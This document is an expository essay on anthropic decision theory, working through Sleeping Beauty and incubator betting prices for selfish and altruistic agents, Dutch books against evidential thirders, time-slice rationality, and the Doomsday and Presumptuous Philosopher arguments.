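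*SUDT* deliberately leaves out these difficulties. It starts from a function that already gives the outcome of every policy in every world, so only the expected utilities need to be calculated. It is meant to solve simple problems and is not meant to replace UDT.

ADT still needs the list of worlds and their weights, and Armstrong's calculations all begin with the non-anthropic probabilities of the worlds and the number of copies in each. But he avoids the search for S by stipulating that the copies are identical and that they all know it. Beauty doesn't need her source code, or to recognise her algorithm in a mass of molecules, because the researchers have told her that any other waking will go the same way. Her price still depends on this being true.

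For agents who aren't identical, a self-confirming linking can partly replace a shared algorithm. Suppose Psy-Kosh's ten people are all ADT agents and adopt the belief that all the deciders will answer alike. Each then compares $550 with $700, says nay, and makes the belief true. Each has to know that the other nine would adopt the same belief, but not what algorithm they run.

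## Agents who care only about themselves

Most of the agents so far have wanted the same thing as their copies, such as money for a charity. Two selfish people in the incubator don't, because each wants the money for herself. Both would say they want "everything to me", but "me" refers to a different person for each. Armstrong compares them to two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. Sleeping Beauty is in the same position if she doesn't care about a day she won't remember.

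### Irrelevant inside details

Beauty's Sunday plan can't bind selfish copies, so Armstrong adds a third principle for them, called irrelevant inside details. Agents should decide alike in two situations if they all know that the situations have the same setup, the same possible linked decisions, and the same utility for each agent under each of those decisions. The setup covers the possible worlds, their probabilities, the number of agents in each world, and the choices those agents face.

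A selfish agent can then make the same decision as an unselfish agent with the same payoffs. In the first version of this argument, in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, Armstrong (2011) compared her with the average utilitarian. A selfish person who buys the coupon at price *x* loses *x* on heads and gains 1 − *x* on tails, whatever her copy does. The average utilitarian's payoffs are the same, so he concluded that selfish people should pay up to 50p.

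By 2017 he had two answers, because he had found two ways an agent can be selfish. To tell these ways apart, he names the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who are identical except for their names. On tails both exist, and on heads only one does, with each equally likely to be the one. This gives three possible worlds.

A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about the person with her body. If the coin lands heads and only Snow White exists, nothing that happens matters to her. A psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty also ignores Snow White on tails, when both exist. But on heads she values whichever of them exists, since that person is psychologically identical to her. The table shows what each agent gets, from Sleeping Beauty's point of view, if everyone buys at price *x*.

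| World | Probability | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2*x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |

The physically selfish agent expects to gain

1/4 × (−*x*) + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × (1 − *x*) = 1/2 − 3*x*/4,

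so her indifference price is £2/3. The psychologically selfish agent expects to gain

1/4 × (−*x*) + 1/4 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × (1 − *x*) = 1/2 − *x*,

so hers is 50p.

### Is the principle only a change of scale?

The psychologically selfish agent's payoffs match the average utilitarian's in every row, so the principle applies to her directly. The physically selfish agent's payoffs don't match anyone else's, but Armstrong points out that her expected utility is half the total utilitarian's and that halving all of an agent's utilities never changes her choices, so she chooses as the total utilitarian does.

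The factor of two does matter if an agent has mixed values. Suppose she gives equal weight to average and total utilitarianism. Her combined gain is (1/2 − *x*) + (1 − 3*x*/2), which is zero at 60p. If she combines average utilitarianism with physical selfishness instead, it is (1/2 − *x*) + (1/2 − 3*x*/4), which is zero at about 57p.

But after rescaling, the two columns match only if we also average the two heads rows. Halving the total utilitarian's payoffs gives −*x*/2, −*x*/2 and 1 − *x*, while the physically selfish agent gets −*x*, 0 and 1 − *x*. Averaging the heads rows means treating Sleeping Beauty as someone who might not exist and who weighs that possibility in advance. In a footnote, Armstrong compares this to Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing who they will be, but he doubts that the veil can extend to not knowing whether one exists.

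A simpler calculation also gives £2/3. The probability that the coin lands heads and Sleeping Beauty exists is 1/4, and the probability that it lands tails and she exists is 1/2, so once she finds that she exists, tails is twice as likely as heads. The zero in the table has the same effect as ruling out the world where she doesn't exist. A thirder could say that the physically selfish agent is just updating on her own existence without calling it that.

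### Can a causal reasoner refuse?

Armstrong expects causal decision theorists to object that the principle assumes evidential reasoning, since it compares only linked decisions. He replies that all agents, including causal reasoners, would want others to behave this way. Because only selfish agents need the principle, he suggests thinking of it as a deal that would benefit them all if they all kept to it.

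This deal links Snow White's and Sleeping Beauty's decisions, but it does not change the price if they are physically selfish, because Snow White's purchases never affect anything that Sleeping Beauty values.

It does matter to psychologically selfish agents. Suppose the coupon costs 60p, with the values and probabilities in Armstrong's table. If both agents would buy whenever they exist, each expects to lose 10p. Sleeping Beauty's own purchases lose her 60p with probability 1/4 and earn her 40p with probability 1/2, an average gain of 5p. But Snow White's purchases cost Sleeping Beauty 15p on average, because Sleeping Beauty shares Snow White's loss on heads but not her gain on tails.

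| At 60p | Snow White would buy | Snow White would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeping Beauty would buy | Each loses 10p | Sleeping Beauty gains 5p, Snow White loses 15p |
| Sleeping Beauty would refuse | Sleeping Beauty loses 15p, Snow White gains 5p | Neither gains or loses |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Sleeping Beauty is 5p better off buying whatever Snow White would do, so a causal reasoner buys, and would buy at any price up to £2/3. Two agents who link their decisions refuse to buy, and each avoids losing 10p. The 50p price therefore depends on the deal, and a causal reasoner can reject it without being inconsistent, just as she can defect against her twin.

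### Next door or in another world

In the comments on Armstrong's 2011 post, a user called Manfred challenged the principle with a selfish version of Psy-Kosh's problem. Ten people again wait to hear whether they are deciders, but each decider now keeps her own payment. Saying "yea" earns her $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails, while "nay" earns $700 either way. She has a 1/10 chance of being a decider on heads and a 9/10 chance on tails. Her expected payment is therefore 1/2 × 1/10 × $100 + 1/2 × 9/10 × $1,000 = $455 if she always says yea, and $350 if she always says nay.

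Manfred thought this broke the principle, because the charity version gives $550 and $700. Armstrong replied that Manfred should have compared selfish agents with average utilitarians, who would add up the payments and divide by ten, which also gives $455 and $350. Manfred accepted the correction. In this game all ten people exist however the coin lands, so they can agree on a plan before anyone knows who will be a decider.

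In his next example, if the first coin lands tails, a second coin determines which of the two tails people is created, so they never exist together. The second coin is also tossed after heads, and the heads person is created only half the time, so that the probabilities stay in proportion. This gives four equally likely worlds, three with one person each and one with nobody. An average utilitarian loses *x* in one of the occupied worlds and gains 1 − *x* in the other two, so she pays up to £2/3, compared with 50p in the ordinary incubator.

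Manfred argued that a selfish person's chance of being any of the three shouldn't change because someone relabels the worlds. Armstrong answered that an average utilitarian does care who else is in her world. He amended the principle to require the same setup, including the same number of people in each world.

This blocks the counterexample but doesn't explain why a selfish person should care about the difference. In both versions she could be any of three people, and the coupon pays each of them the same amount. The only change is that another person lives in a different world instead of the next room. If this raises her price from 50p to 67p, she is responding to someone whose welfare she says she doesn't care about.

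### Learning which room you are in

Dai raised a different problem. Suppose the person created on heads is always in Room 1. A selfish person learns that she is in Room 1 and can buy a ticket that pays £1 on heads. How much should she pay for it?

Armstrong found that the most she will pay depends on when she decides. Suppose she decides before learning her room what she would pay if she turned out to be in Room 1. She would gain 1 − *x* on heads. On tails she has an even chance of being in Room 2 and paying nothing, so her expected loss is only *x*/2. She would therefore commit to paying up to £2/3. But once she knows that she is in Room 1, she no longer averages over the two rooms. She gains 1 − *x* on heads and loses *x* on tails, so she will pay only up to £1/2.

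Armstrong acknowledged that someone could exploit an agent who changes her mind like this. For example, a trader sells her the ticket for 65p in advance, with a refund if she is in Room 2. If she is in Room 1, he offers her 51p for it and she accepts, losing 14p however the coin landed. If she is in Room 2, she gets the refund and breaks even.

A related puzzle arises if the person created on heads is equally likely to be in either room. A selfish halfer will pay up to 50p for the usual coupon on tails. If she learns which room she is in, her price rises to £2/3, whichever room it is. At 60p she therefore refuses the coupon, although she knows she would buy it after learning her room. A commenter on *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* found this strange because the room doesn't affect the payoff.

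A psychologically selfish agent could keep her price the same by sticking to the deal with Snow White after learning her own identity. But it is hard to call this selfish, because Sleeping Beauty, knowing that she is Sleeping Beauty, would turn down a coupon she would otherwise want in order to spare Snow White a loss in a world where Sleeping Beauty never existed.

In Dai's other example, nobody is created. Researchers toss a coin, tell 99 of 100 people how it landed, and tell the remaining person the opposite. A selfish person who hears "heads" should surely pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. Armstrong got this answer by averaging over all 100 people, since 99 of them would gain from buying the ticket if the coin landed heads and one would lose if it landed tails.

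Dai objected that Armstrong had averaged over fewer people in the Room 1 case, counting only those who might be her. If she averages only over people who heard "heads", each of whom gains 1 − *x* on heads and loses *x* on tails, her price is 50 cents. She would then never change her odds unless her evidence ruled out a world. In an infinite universe, where every observation occurs somewhere, she would never learn anything. Armstrong's preliminary reply was that she must also take into account that people are much more likely to hear "heads" if the coin landed heads. That gives the right price, but it is an ordinary update on her evidence. The reference class problem therefore returns for selfish agents, as the question of which people might be "me".

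### The gnome in the empty cell

In the forum post *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a user called Beluga argues that selfish people should pay £2/3. Beluga puts a gnome in each of the incubator's two cells before the coin toss. If a person appears in its cell, the gnome adopts her goals and advises her. Each gnome faces four equally likely cases, since it may be in either cell and the coin may land either way. A person appears in its cell in three of them, and two of those three are tails. Using only ordinary updating, the gnome therefore recommends paying up to £2/3, and Beluga sees no reason for a selfish person to ignore its advice.

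The same method leads to bad advice for unselfish people. A gnome who updates and then counts both purchases tells total utilitarians to pay 80p, the evidential thirder's price. This is wrong because a total utilitarian's gnome should still care about the other cell when its own is empty. A commenter therefore added the condition that the gnome and the person must have the same values in every world, including those where the person doesn't exist. The commenter thought that selfish people easily meet this condition because they are indifferent to worlds without them.

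Armstrong tested the argument by changing only the gnome in the empty cell, which never advises anyone:

- If it is indifferent, the expected gain is 1/2 − 3*x*/4 and the price is £2/3.
- If it adopts the goals of the nearest person, the expected gain is 1/2 − *x* and the price is 50p.
- If it hates the person in the other cell, her loss on heads counts as its gain. The two heads cases cancel, and the price is £1.

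Beluga answered that only the indifferent gnome represents a selfish person, but this assumes the point at issue. The indifferent gnome has the values of Armstrong's physically selfish agent, and the gnome that adopts the nearest person's goals has the values of his psychologically selfish agent.

Beluga then played devil's advocate and made a good case for the other side. A selfish person might say that she cares about the occupant of her cell only because that occupant is her. If the coin had landed the other way, the incubator might have put somebody else there, and that person would be no more her than the person next door. Ordinary selfishness is based on the connection between a person's past and future selves, but two people the incubator might have created share no past. Beluga wondered whether both kinds of egoist are coherent, one betting like a thirder and the other like a halfer.

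### Does selfishness last?

Armstrong concludes that selfishness is "not a stable concept", because agents who can change their definition of it will have a reason to do so. A comment on Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* gives an example in which an egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for herself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist wants the chooser to pick the two units for the other copy, since she expects to become both of them. But once the copies exist, the chooser will pick the one unit for herself. The egoist would therefore rather change her values before she is copied.

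This example needs someone who exists before the copying. The people the incubator creates did not exist beforehand, so the example doesn't settle which kind of selfishness they should adopt. An agent can also have a definite price today even if she would like to have different values tomorrow.

Dai's own question was how an agent could have selfish values at all. UDT assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, and "the money I own" is not a feature of a history until someone specifies who "I" am. He described three possible designs:

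1. The agent values its own perceptions, like AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises a reward signal it receives.
2. The agent has fixed values that include a detailed description of itself.
3. The agent begins by caring about everyone, and after each observation stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

Agents of the first and third designs refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, so they would want to modify themselves. The second design avoids this but relies on a detailed self-description, which people aren't born with. One commenter suggested that a brain needs only a way of pointing to itself, much as a memory address refers to whatever a particular computer has stored there. This may explain how people manage to be selfish. The pointer doesn't help determine the coupon's price, because the people the incubator creates have identical pointers that refer to different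 bodies.

The third design doesn't determine the price either. The incubator's two people have made exactly the same observations, so each still cares about both and must choose between adding their gains and averaging them. If one of them then learns that she is in Room 1, she stops caring about the person in Room 2.

Dai noticed that such an agent would want to stop its values from changing further. A person might instead decide that the past changes were mistakes and try to reverse them. But if she restored the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. Dai didn't know which of these a selfish person should do.

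ADT gives a definite price once someone fills in every row of Armstrong's table, including the row where Sleeping Beauty never exists. Anyone who defends £2/3 has to show why a selfish person who can't tell which body she has should be indifferent to that row. Anyone who defends 50p has to explain why she should count another person's loss there as her own, and why the deal with Snow White still binds her once she knows who she is. Armstrong also has to show that filling in the row is a choice of values and not a hidden belief about the coin. Beluga thinks asking how a selfish person should bet is the most sensible way to turn the question of Beauty's probability into a decision. If so, halfers and thirders can continue their argument by disagreeing about what goes in that row.

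## Whether a plan nobody made can bind the agent who wakes

Agents who share a cause avoid the trouble with selfishness, but their prices under ADT still come from judging the decision in advance. Beauty makes a plan on Sunday and keeps to it when she wakes. If abandoning it looks better to her then, she needs a reason to keep it. The usual reason is that agents who abandon such plans can lose money for certain.

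### Briggs's bets

Briggs constructed a Dutch book against a Beauty who follows EDT and accepts SIA. Beauty knows the whole arrangement in advance, so the bookie doesn't need to deceive her. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* gives the stakes, where *e* is a small sum that makes each bet slightly better than fair:

- The Sunday bet wins $(15 + 2*e*) on heads and loses $(15 − *e*) on tails.
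- The waking bet, which she can take each time she wakes, loses $(20 − *e*) on heads and wins $(5 + *e*) on tails.

On Sunday everyone gives heads a probability of 1/2. The Sunday bet is therefore worth 1/2 × (15 + 2*e*) − 1/2 × (15 − *e*) = 3*e*/2, so everyone accepts it, but they disagree about the waking bet.

| Beauty | Expected gain from the waking bet | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| EDT with SIA | 1/3 × (−20 + *e*) + 2/3 × 2(5 + *e*) = 5*e*/3 | Accepts |
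| CDT with SIA | 1/3 × (−20 + *e*) + 2/3 × (5 + *e*) = −10/3 + *e* | Refuses |
| EDT with SSA | 1/2 × (−20 + *e*) + 1/2 × 2(5 + *e*) = −5 + 3*e*/2 | Refuses |
| ADT, total utilitarian | 1/2 × (−20 + *e*) + 1/2 × 2(5 + *e*) = −5 + 3*e*/2 | Refuses |

Risking $20 to win $5 makes sense only to someone who gives tails at least four times the weight of heads. The evidential thirder, by double counting, gives tails exactly four times the weight, while the other three give it only twice the weight.

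If the coin lands heads, the evidential thirder wins 15 + 2*e* on Sunday and loses 20 − *e* when she wakes. If it lands tails, she loses 15 − *e* on Sunday and wins 5 + *e* twice. Either way she ends up 5 − 3*e* poorer, which is $4.70 if *e* is 10 cents.

Beauty's loss comes entirely from the waking bet. With *e* at 10 cents, that bet costs her $19.90 on heads and earns her $10.20 on tails, an average loss of $4.85. The Sunday bet earns her 15 cents on average and makes her total loss the same however the coin lands. Someone who foresees her own later choices can often escape a trap like this by turning down the first offer, but if Beauty refused the Sunday bet, she would only exchange a certain loss of $4.70 for an average loss of $4.85. To avoid the loss she has to refuse the waking bet, but when she wakes she expects to gain about 17 cents by accepting it.

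Her critics must therefore hold that the average over both results of the coin, as of Sunday, still counts against her after she wakes. Armstrong offers his principle of consistency over time to support this. He calls it the missing piece in Dutch books of this kind because it makes the people who take the separate bets act as if they were one person.

### With and without a commitment

DiGiovanni denies that Sunday's average still counts, and defends the evidential thirder by distinguishing two situations. In the first, she can commit on Sunday to taking only some of the bets. She hasn't yet updated on anything and can see that the two bets together lose money, so she commits to taking only the Sunday bet, and nobody can exploit her. The commitment raises her expected result from a loss of $4.70 to a gain of 15 cents, so she would pay up to $4.85 for the chance to make it.

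Now suppose she takes the Sunday bet and wakes without having committed to anything. She thinks tails is likely enough to make the waking bet worth taking, and DiGiovanni sees no reason for her not to. On Sunday, the world where the coin landed the other way had as much weight as the actual one, but that world doesn't exist. He compares this to counterfactual mugging, where an agent should commit to paying in advance if she can, but needn't pay if she is "born into" the problem.

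A committed Beauty bets against her own belief that tails has a probability of 2/3. DiGiovanni sees no inconsistency in this, because EDT recommends the best available act, and a commitment makes some acts unavailable.

Other people may take it as a basic principle that every decision should be the best one according to some fixed prior. DiGiovanni admits he can't prove them wrong. But then the Dutch book adds little to their case, since it shows only that people who accept the principle shouldn't act like people who reject it.

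His defence depends heavily on what counts as a commitment. Armstrong thinks an agent might simply decide to be consistent and make the effort. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, argues that intending to do something doesn't bind your later self to do it. He accepts that people often follow through, as when they go to the gym or keep a friend's secret, but in those cases habit or conscience makes the later act easier. He can't imagine getting himself to leave money behind in a version of Newcomb's problem where he can see what is in both boxes.

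Beauty's temptation is much weaker. She gives up only 17 cents by keeping her resolution, and even a slight dislike of breaking resolutions would outweigh that. But a bookie can strengthen the temptation. If the waking bet lost $20 on heads and won $8 on tails, she would expect to gain $4 by accepting it, although a plan to accept would still lose $2 on average.

DiGiovanni also discusses Carlsmith's challenge about Parfit's hitchhiker, who will die in the desert unless a driver predicts that she will pay him once they reach the city. If she could, she would gladly attach a bomb to her arm that would explode unless she paid. Carlsmith wonders why she shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni replies by asking about the hitchhiker's mother, who values her daughter's life as much as the daughter does. If the mother meets them in the city and the driver, who is frail and harmless, demands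 that she burn $5, why doesn't she just burn it? The comparison works only if the hitchhiker in the city is as separate from the hitchhiker in the desert as her mother is.

### One person as many decision-makers

DiGiovanni takes this idea from Brian Hedden, who argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that, for the purpose of judging rationality, two stages of one person's life are related in much the same way as two different people. On his view, your earlier beliefs affect what you ought to believe now only through their effects on your present state of mind, and you should treat your own past and future opinions as you would treat anyone else's.

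Hedden describes an apparent counterexample to this, a physicist called Fickle Frank who adopts four different interpretations of quantum mechanics in one day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, while a room full of physicists who hold those four views may all be reasonable. Hedden explains that the physicists may disagree because they have different evidence. If they all had the same evidence, as Frank does throughout the day, they too would have to agree.

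One of Hedden's arguments uses a teleporter that scans a woman in New York, vaporises her, and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original woman, but we can work out what the Los Angeles duplicate ought to believe, given her evidence, without settling that question. Hedden concludes that rules of rational belief shouldn't mention personal identity. He therefore rejects the standard rule for updating, which requires your new beliefs to fit your old ones, and replaces it with a rule about which beliefs your present evidence supports.

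Hedden's paper covers only belief. DiGiovanni applies the same idea to decisions, and says a loss like Beauty's results from the choices of two agents, neither of whom can entirely control it. Separate people can lose money this way. Suppose one physicist pays $8 for a ticket worth $10 if the many-worlds interpretation is true, and another pays $8 for a ticket worth $10 if a rival interpretation is true. At most one ticket pays out, so together they lose at least $6, but nobody calls either of them irrational for that.

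Unlike the physicists, though, Beauty's stages share a bank account. If both physicists were betting from the same research fund, they would have good reason to agree on their bets in advance. DiGiovanni can accept this, because he thinks Sunday's Beauty should bind her later selves if she can. He denies only that they must act as if she had bound them when she hasn't.

A stronger reason for doubt is that on Sunday, Beauty expects her later self to bet worse. Normally, if you are about to learn something for free, you expect to make better decisions afterwards, even by your present standards. Beauty knows on Sunday exactly what she will think when she wakes, and she expects acting on it to cost her $4.85. DiGiovanni can explain this expected loss by saying that waking changes how likely she thinks tails is and that EDT makes her count both payoffs. But the expected loss is also a reason to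 suspect that she is counting the wakings twice.

Podgorski also objects to Hedden's view, arguing that reasoning takes time and that some requirements of rationality apply to the whole process, not just to a person at each moment. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden finds Podgorski's examples unconvincing but allows that there may be requirements on reasoning, as long as they derive from more basic requirements on a person at a single moment. Even if Podgorski is right, the objection helps Armstrong only in Beauty's case. She could treat keeping her resolution as the last step in a process that began on Sunday, but the people in the incubator have no such process to complete.

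### Agents who would stop updating

Dai questioned DiGiovanni's defence in the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. If he expected his future self to act against his present preferences, he would rewrite himself to stop updating and to give up selfish values. He wouldn't dictate specific choices, because his future self might have more computing power and could work out better ones. Many other agents would have the same reason to rewrite themselves, and their successors would inherit the change, so most agents at most times would no longer update. Dai found it strange that updating could be correct if almost nobody did it.

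DiGiovanni agreed that such an agent should rewrite herself. But she would adopt the prior she held at that time, which would already reflect what she had learned, so she would have no reason to undo her earlier updates. He was also unsurprised by the number of agents who don't update, because their predecessors bound them not to, whereas no predecessor bound him. His answer seems right, since the fact that most employees follow their employer's instructions gives someone without an employer no reason to follow them.

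Dai then gave a better version of the argument. Suppose DiGiovanni resolves today that if he ever becomes convinced he should stop updating, he will go back to the prior he has today. If that happens, he might reflect that at fifteen he would have resolved to go back to the prior he had then, had he known about the idea. He didn't make that resolution only because of a historical accident, and Dai saw nothing to stop him from correcting the accident by acting as if he had.

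DiGiovanni replied that, from his present point of view, he had made no mistake. Someone who had to choose between plans before knowing who they were might wish he had acted differently, but he isn't that person. Another commenter raised a different objection, asking why a person's present self should be able to lock in its views forever, and whether Dai would want his ten-year-old self to have had that power.

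Dai's case raises a difficulty about commitments that consist only of a resolution. Suppose one Beauty spends five spare minutes on Sunday resolving to refuse the waking bet, and another falls asleep before she thinks of it. It would be odd if this alone meant that they should bet differently. DiGiovanni can avoid the oddity by saying that a resolution binds neither of them, but then far fewer people can protect themselves by committing in advance. Armstrong can avoid it by saying that both should refuse, but then he has to give a resolution that nobody made the same force as a real one.

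### When nobody existed on Sunday

The people in the incubator don't even have a fifteen-year-old self who might have made a resolution. DiGiovanni objects specifically to using sure losses to justify views about anthropics when you never had an earlier self who would want to bind you.

Briggs's Dutch book also fails in the incubator, because nobody exists before the toss to take the Sunday bet, which leaves only the waking bet. If the people in the incubator accept it, their cause loses about $20 on heads and gains about $10 on tails, so it has an even chance of coming out ahead. Critics can still object to the average loss of about $5, but the loss is no longer certain.

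Armstrong's consistency principle doesn't cover these people, since there was no earlier Beauty to make a commitment for them. He therefore relies on the principle of irrelevant outside details, under which they should decide as they would if someone had existed beforehand and made a plan for them. He motivates this principle with the case of a Beauty who loses her memories from before Monday and wouldn't pay to recover them.

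The intuition that she wouldn't pay for the memories is sound insofar as they give her no useful information. But she would also pay nothing if she intended to ignore her Sunday plan whether or not she remembered it. An evidential thirder who thinks resolutions never bind anyone accepts the waking bet either way, so the memories are worthless to her too. Her refusal to pay suggests that she should bet the same way with and without the memories, but it doesn't show which way.

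The argument can also run in reverse. In the incubator case, an evidential thirder accepts the waking bet. If we add an original person from whom the machine copied her, and treat that person as an irrelevant detail, then copies of an original person should accept the bet too, whatever the original planned for them. Hedden's followers may find this version attractive, since they already think a duplicate's beliefs should depend on her present evidence and not on whose duplicate she is. We can reach Armstrong's conclusion instead only if we are already more confident that plans bind people than that people should act on their updated beliefs.

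A third kind of Beauty shows that the refusal to pay for lost memories can also be misleading, because she refuses even though the memories would change her decision. She keeps any commitment she remembers, but otherwise acts as an evidential thirder. Once she has forgotten her commitment to refuse the waking bet, she wants to accept it. She won't pay to get her memory back, because remembering would make her give up a bet she wants to take.

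Armstrong also remarked that the earlier Beauty wouldn't want her later self to pay for the memories, but this Beauty's earlier self would, because forgetting the commitment costs her $4.85 on average. If she bought a reminder at every waking, she would pay the fee once on heads and twice on tails, or 1.5 times on average, so on Sunday she would want her later selves to pay up to about $3.23 each time. Armstrong's remark assumes that she would bet the same way whether or not she remembered the plan, the claim the example was supposed to support.

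The memory drug is therefore not enough to support his use of the principle. This is clearer if we go through the ways he lists of making a commitment. Putting money in escrow or making a public promise changes the consequences of breaking the commitment, and being tied to a mast removes a choice. The people in the incubator face different consequences or choices from Beauty's, so the principle doesn't apply to them. If Beauty rewrites her own decision procedure, the people in the incubator are identical to her copies only if the machine happens to build them with the same procedure. If it builds evidential thirders instead, they will accept the waking bet, and the principle gives them no reason to change. Beauty can also decide to be consistent, but the people in the incubator have no earlier decision to be consistent with.

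Linking the agents' decisions doesn't solve this problem. Armstrong argues that a common ancestor of several agents would want them all to adopt any belief that made them cooperate, but the people in the incubator have no such ancestor either. They could still adopt the belief "we decide alike" for themselves, but two evidential thirders already hold that belief, correctly, and they pay up to 80p for the coupon. An ADT agent stops at 67p only because the definition of ADT also requires her to use the outside probabilities.

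A better case against the evidential thirder doesn't need an ancestor. Suppose two laboratories each run an incubator with its own coin, and everyone they create serves the same cause, faces the waking bet and reasons in the same way. A woman in one incubator gives the other incubator's coin a probability of 1/2 for heads, because her own existence is no evidence about it. She therefore expects the cause to lose $4.85 if the people in the other incubator accept, and to gain 17 cents if the people in her own accept. Since everyone will choose alike, she expects accepting to cost the cause $4.68, so she refuses, and everyone else refuses for the same reason.

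Real people who share her goals now hold the outside view, and she reaches the right decision by her own standards. But if the other laboratory closes, she accepts the bet again, although nothing about her own incubator has changed. DiGiovanni could accept this result, since the people whose losses made her refuse no longer exist. Others will find it hard to believe that she should have needed those people to see that the bet was bad.

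She could also refuse the bet in a single incubator without relying on any plan, ancestor or neighbour. If she follows EDT but doesn't treat her own existence as evidence about the coin, she gives heads a probability of 1/2, counts both payoffs on tails, and expects to lose $4.85 by accepting. Her choice then depends only on her present point of view, so even a follower of Hedden could make it. But she has to defend the claim that her existence is no evidence of how the coin landed, and Armstrong designed ADT so that nobody would have to settle that question.

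## When the agent does not know what universe it is in

Outside probabilities are easy to find when researchers describe the whole experiment. Beauty has to supply them herself if she doesn't know how many copies she has, how many other people exist, or which theory of the cosmos is true. ADT can handle some of this ignorance by averaging over the possibilities, but the price she will pay for a bet then depends on guesses that nobody can check the way they could check a coin toss.

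### Copies and bystanders she cannot count

Armstrong always fixes the number of wakings, but his method extends easily to a Beauty who is unsure of it. If tails brings *N* wakings, a total utilitarian who buys at price *x* gains *N*(1 − *x*) on tails. When *N* is uncertain, only its expected value E[*N*] matters to her. She is indifferent when

1/2 × E[*N*](1 − *x*) = 1/2 × *x*,

so her price is E[*N*]/(E[*N*] + 1).

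Suppose that tails has a 90 per cent chance of meaning two wakings and a 10 per cent chance of meaning a hundred. The expected number of wakings on tails is then 11.8, of which the unlikely case contributes 10, and she pays up to 92p. At 80p, she loses 80p on heads, gains 40p if tails means two wakings, and gains £20 if it means a hundred, so she makes 78p per experiment on average. If she knew that tails meant two wakings, buying at 80p would lose her 20p on average.

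A causal thirder would also pay 92p, but for a different reason. On waking, she would conclude that if the coin fell tails, there is an 85 per cent chance that she is woken a hundred times. The total utilitarian leaves this chance at 10 per cent but counts all hundred purchases she would make in that case. A Beauty who averages over her copies doesn't need to know *N*, because her price is 50p whatever its value.

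The average utilitarian who also cares about outsiders has more to worry about. Suppose that, however the coin lands, there is an even chance that no outsiders exist and an even chance that 1,000 do. In the empty world, buying lowers the average by *x* on heads and raises it by 1 − *x* on tails. In the crowded world, it lowers the average by *x*/1,001 or raises it by 2(1 − *x*)/1,002. Taking both cases together, she is indifferent when

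*x*(1 + 1/1,001) = (1 − *x*)(1 + 2/1,002),

which gives a price of about 50.02p. If she had known that there were 1,000 outsiders, she would have paid 67p. She would also have paid 67p if she had used the average number of outsiders, 500, as though it were the true number.

The empty world dominates because a pound changes the average there about a thousand times as much as in the crowded one. Even a 1 in 670 chance that nobody else exists would lower her price from 67p to 58p, halfway to what she would pay if she were certain of being alone. An average utilitarian therefore has to take seriously some nearly empty worlds that other people can safely ignore.

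### The Doomsday argument

A halfer who counted the outsiders in her reference class would also bet at about 50p, but her reason would be that she had become 99.85 per cent sure there were no outsiders. The Doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to the future of humanity. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gives a worked version, based on the one John Leslie defended and credited to Brandon Carter.

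You are roughly the 60 billionth human. Suppose you think humanity is equally likely to total 100 billion people, because we destroy ourselves, or 100 trillion, because we colonise the galaxy. Under SSA, with all humans in the reference class, your chance of having any particular birth rank is one divided by the total. Your actual rank is therefore a thousand times as likely if humanity ends early, so learning it lowers the probability that we colonise the galaxy from 1/2 to about 1/1,000. SIA cancels this shift, because it begins by giving the larger population a thousand times the weight.

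Armstrong's choice between two coupons can be worked out for populations of any size. Let *p* be the probability that humanity survives, *L* the population if it does, and *S* the smaller population if it doesn't. To an average utilitarian, the survival coupon is worth *p*/*L*. The coupon on an unrelated event with the same probability is worth

*p* × (*p*/*L* + (1 − *p*)/*S*),

because it can pay in either population. Dividing the second value by the first gives *p* + (1 − *p*)*L*/*S*. With the earlier figures (*p* = 1/2 and *L* a hundred times *S*), this is 50.5. A total utilitarian values both coupons at *p* and doesn't care which she gets.

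Neal thinks we can tell that the Doomsday argument is wrong without finding the mistake, because its conclusion depends on who belongs in the reference class. He argues that choosing the class is, if anything, an ethical judgement, which shouldn't affect our beliefs about whether humans will reach other stars. The same logic would lead people in a Himalayan village of a hundred, who know only that theirs is the highest settlement on Earth, to the strange conclusion that the world probably holds a few million people rather than a few billion.

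ADT answers the complaint about ethics by confining the ethical judgement to the bet. But another of Neal's objections also applies to the average utilitarian. Suppose archaeologists discover that ancient China had 100 billion more inhabitants than previously thought. The smaller total doubles to 200 billion, while the larger one hardly changes. Under SSA, the odds of colonising the galaxy improve from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, and Neal asks why news about ancient China should have this effect. For the average utilitarian, the unrelated coupon was worth about 500 times as much as the survival coupon before the discovery, and is worth about 250 times as much after it.

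She has made no factual mistake, since her ethics include the ancient dead in the average. She could avoid the result by averaging only over people alive when the coupons pay out, if that population would be the same size in either case. Someone who finds her preference for the unrelated coupon intolerable has a reason to reject average utilitarianism, but learns nothing about human extinction.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

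SIA has the opposite difficulty because it favours large populations, as in Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher thought experiment. In Armstrong's version, one possible universe has a trillion observers and the other has a trillion trillion trillion. The philosopher will bet on the larger one at odds of a trillion trillion to one, and would do so even against strong experimental evidence.

Armstrong notices that the larger universe in the story must contain more philosophers as well as more observers. If each universe contained one presumptuous philosopher, SIA would give even odds. The larger universe would have a trillion trillion times as many people he might have been, but his chance of being the philosopher among them would be smaller by the same factor. Armstrong therefore puts one philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger one.

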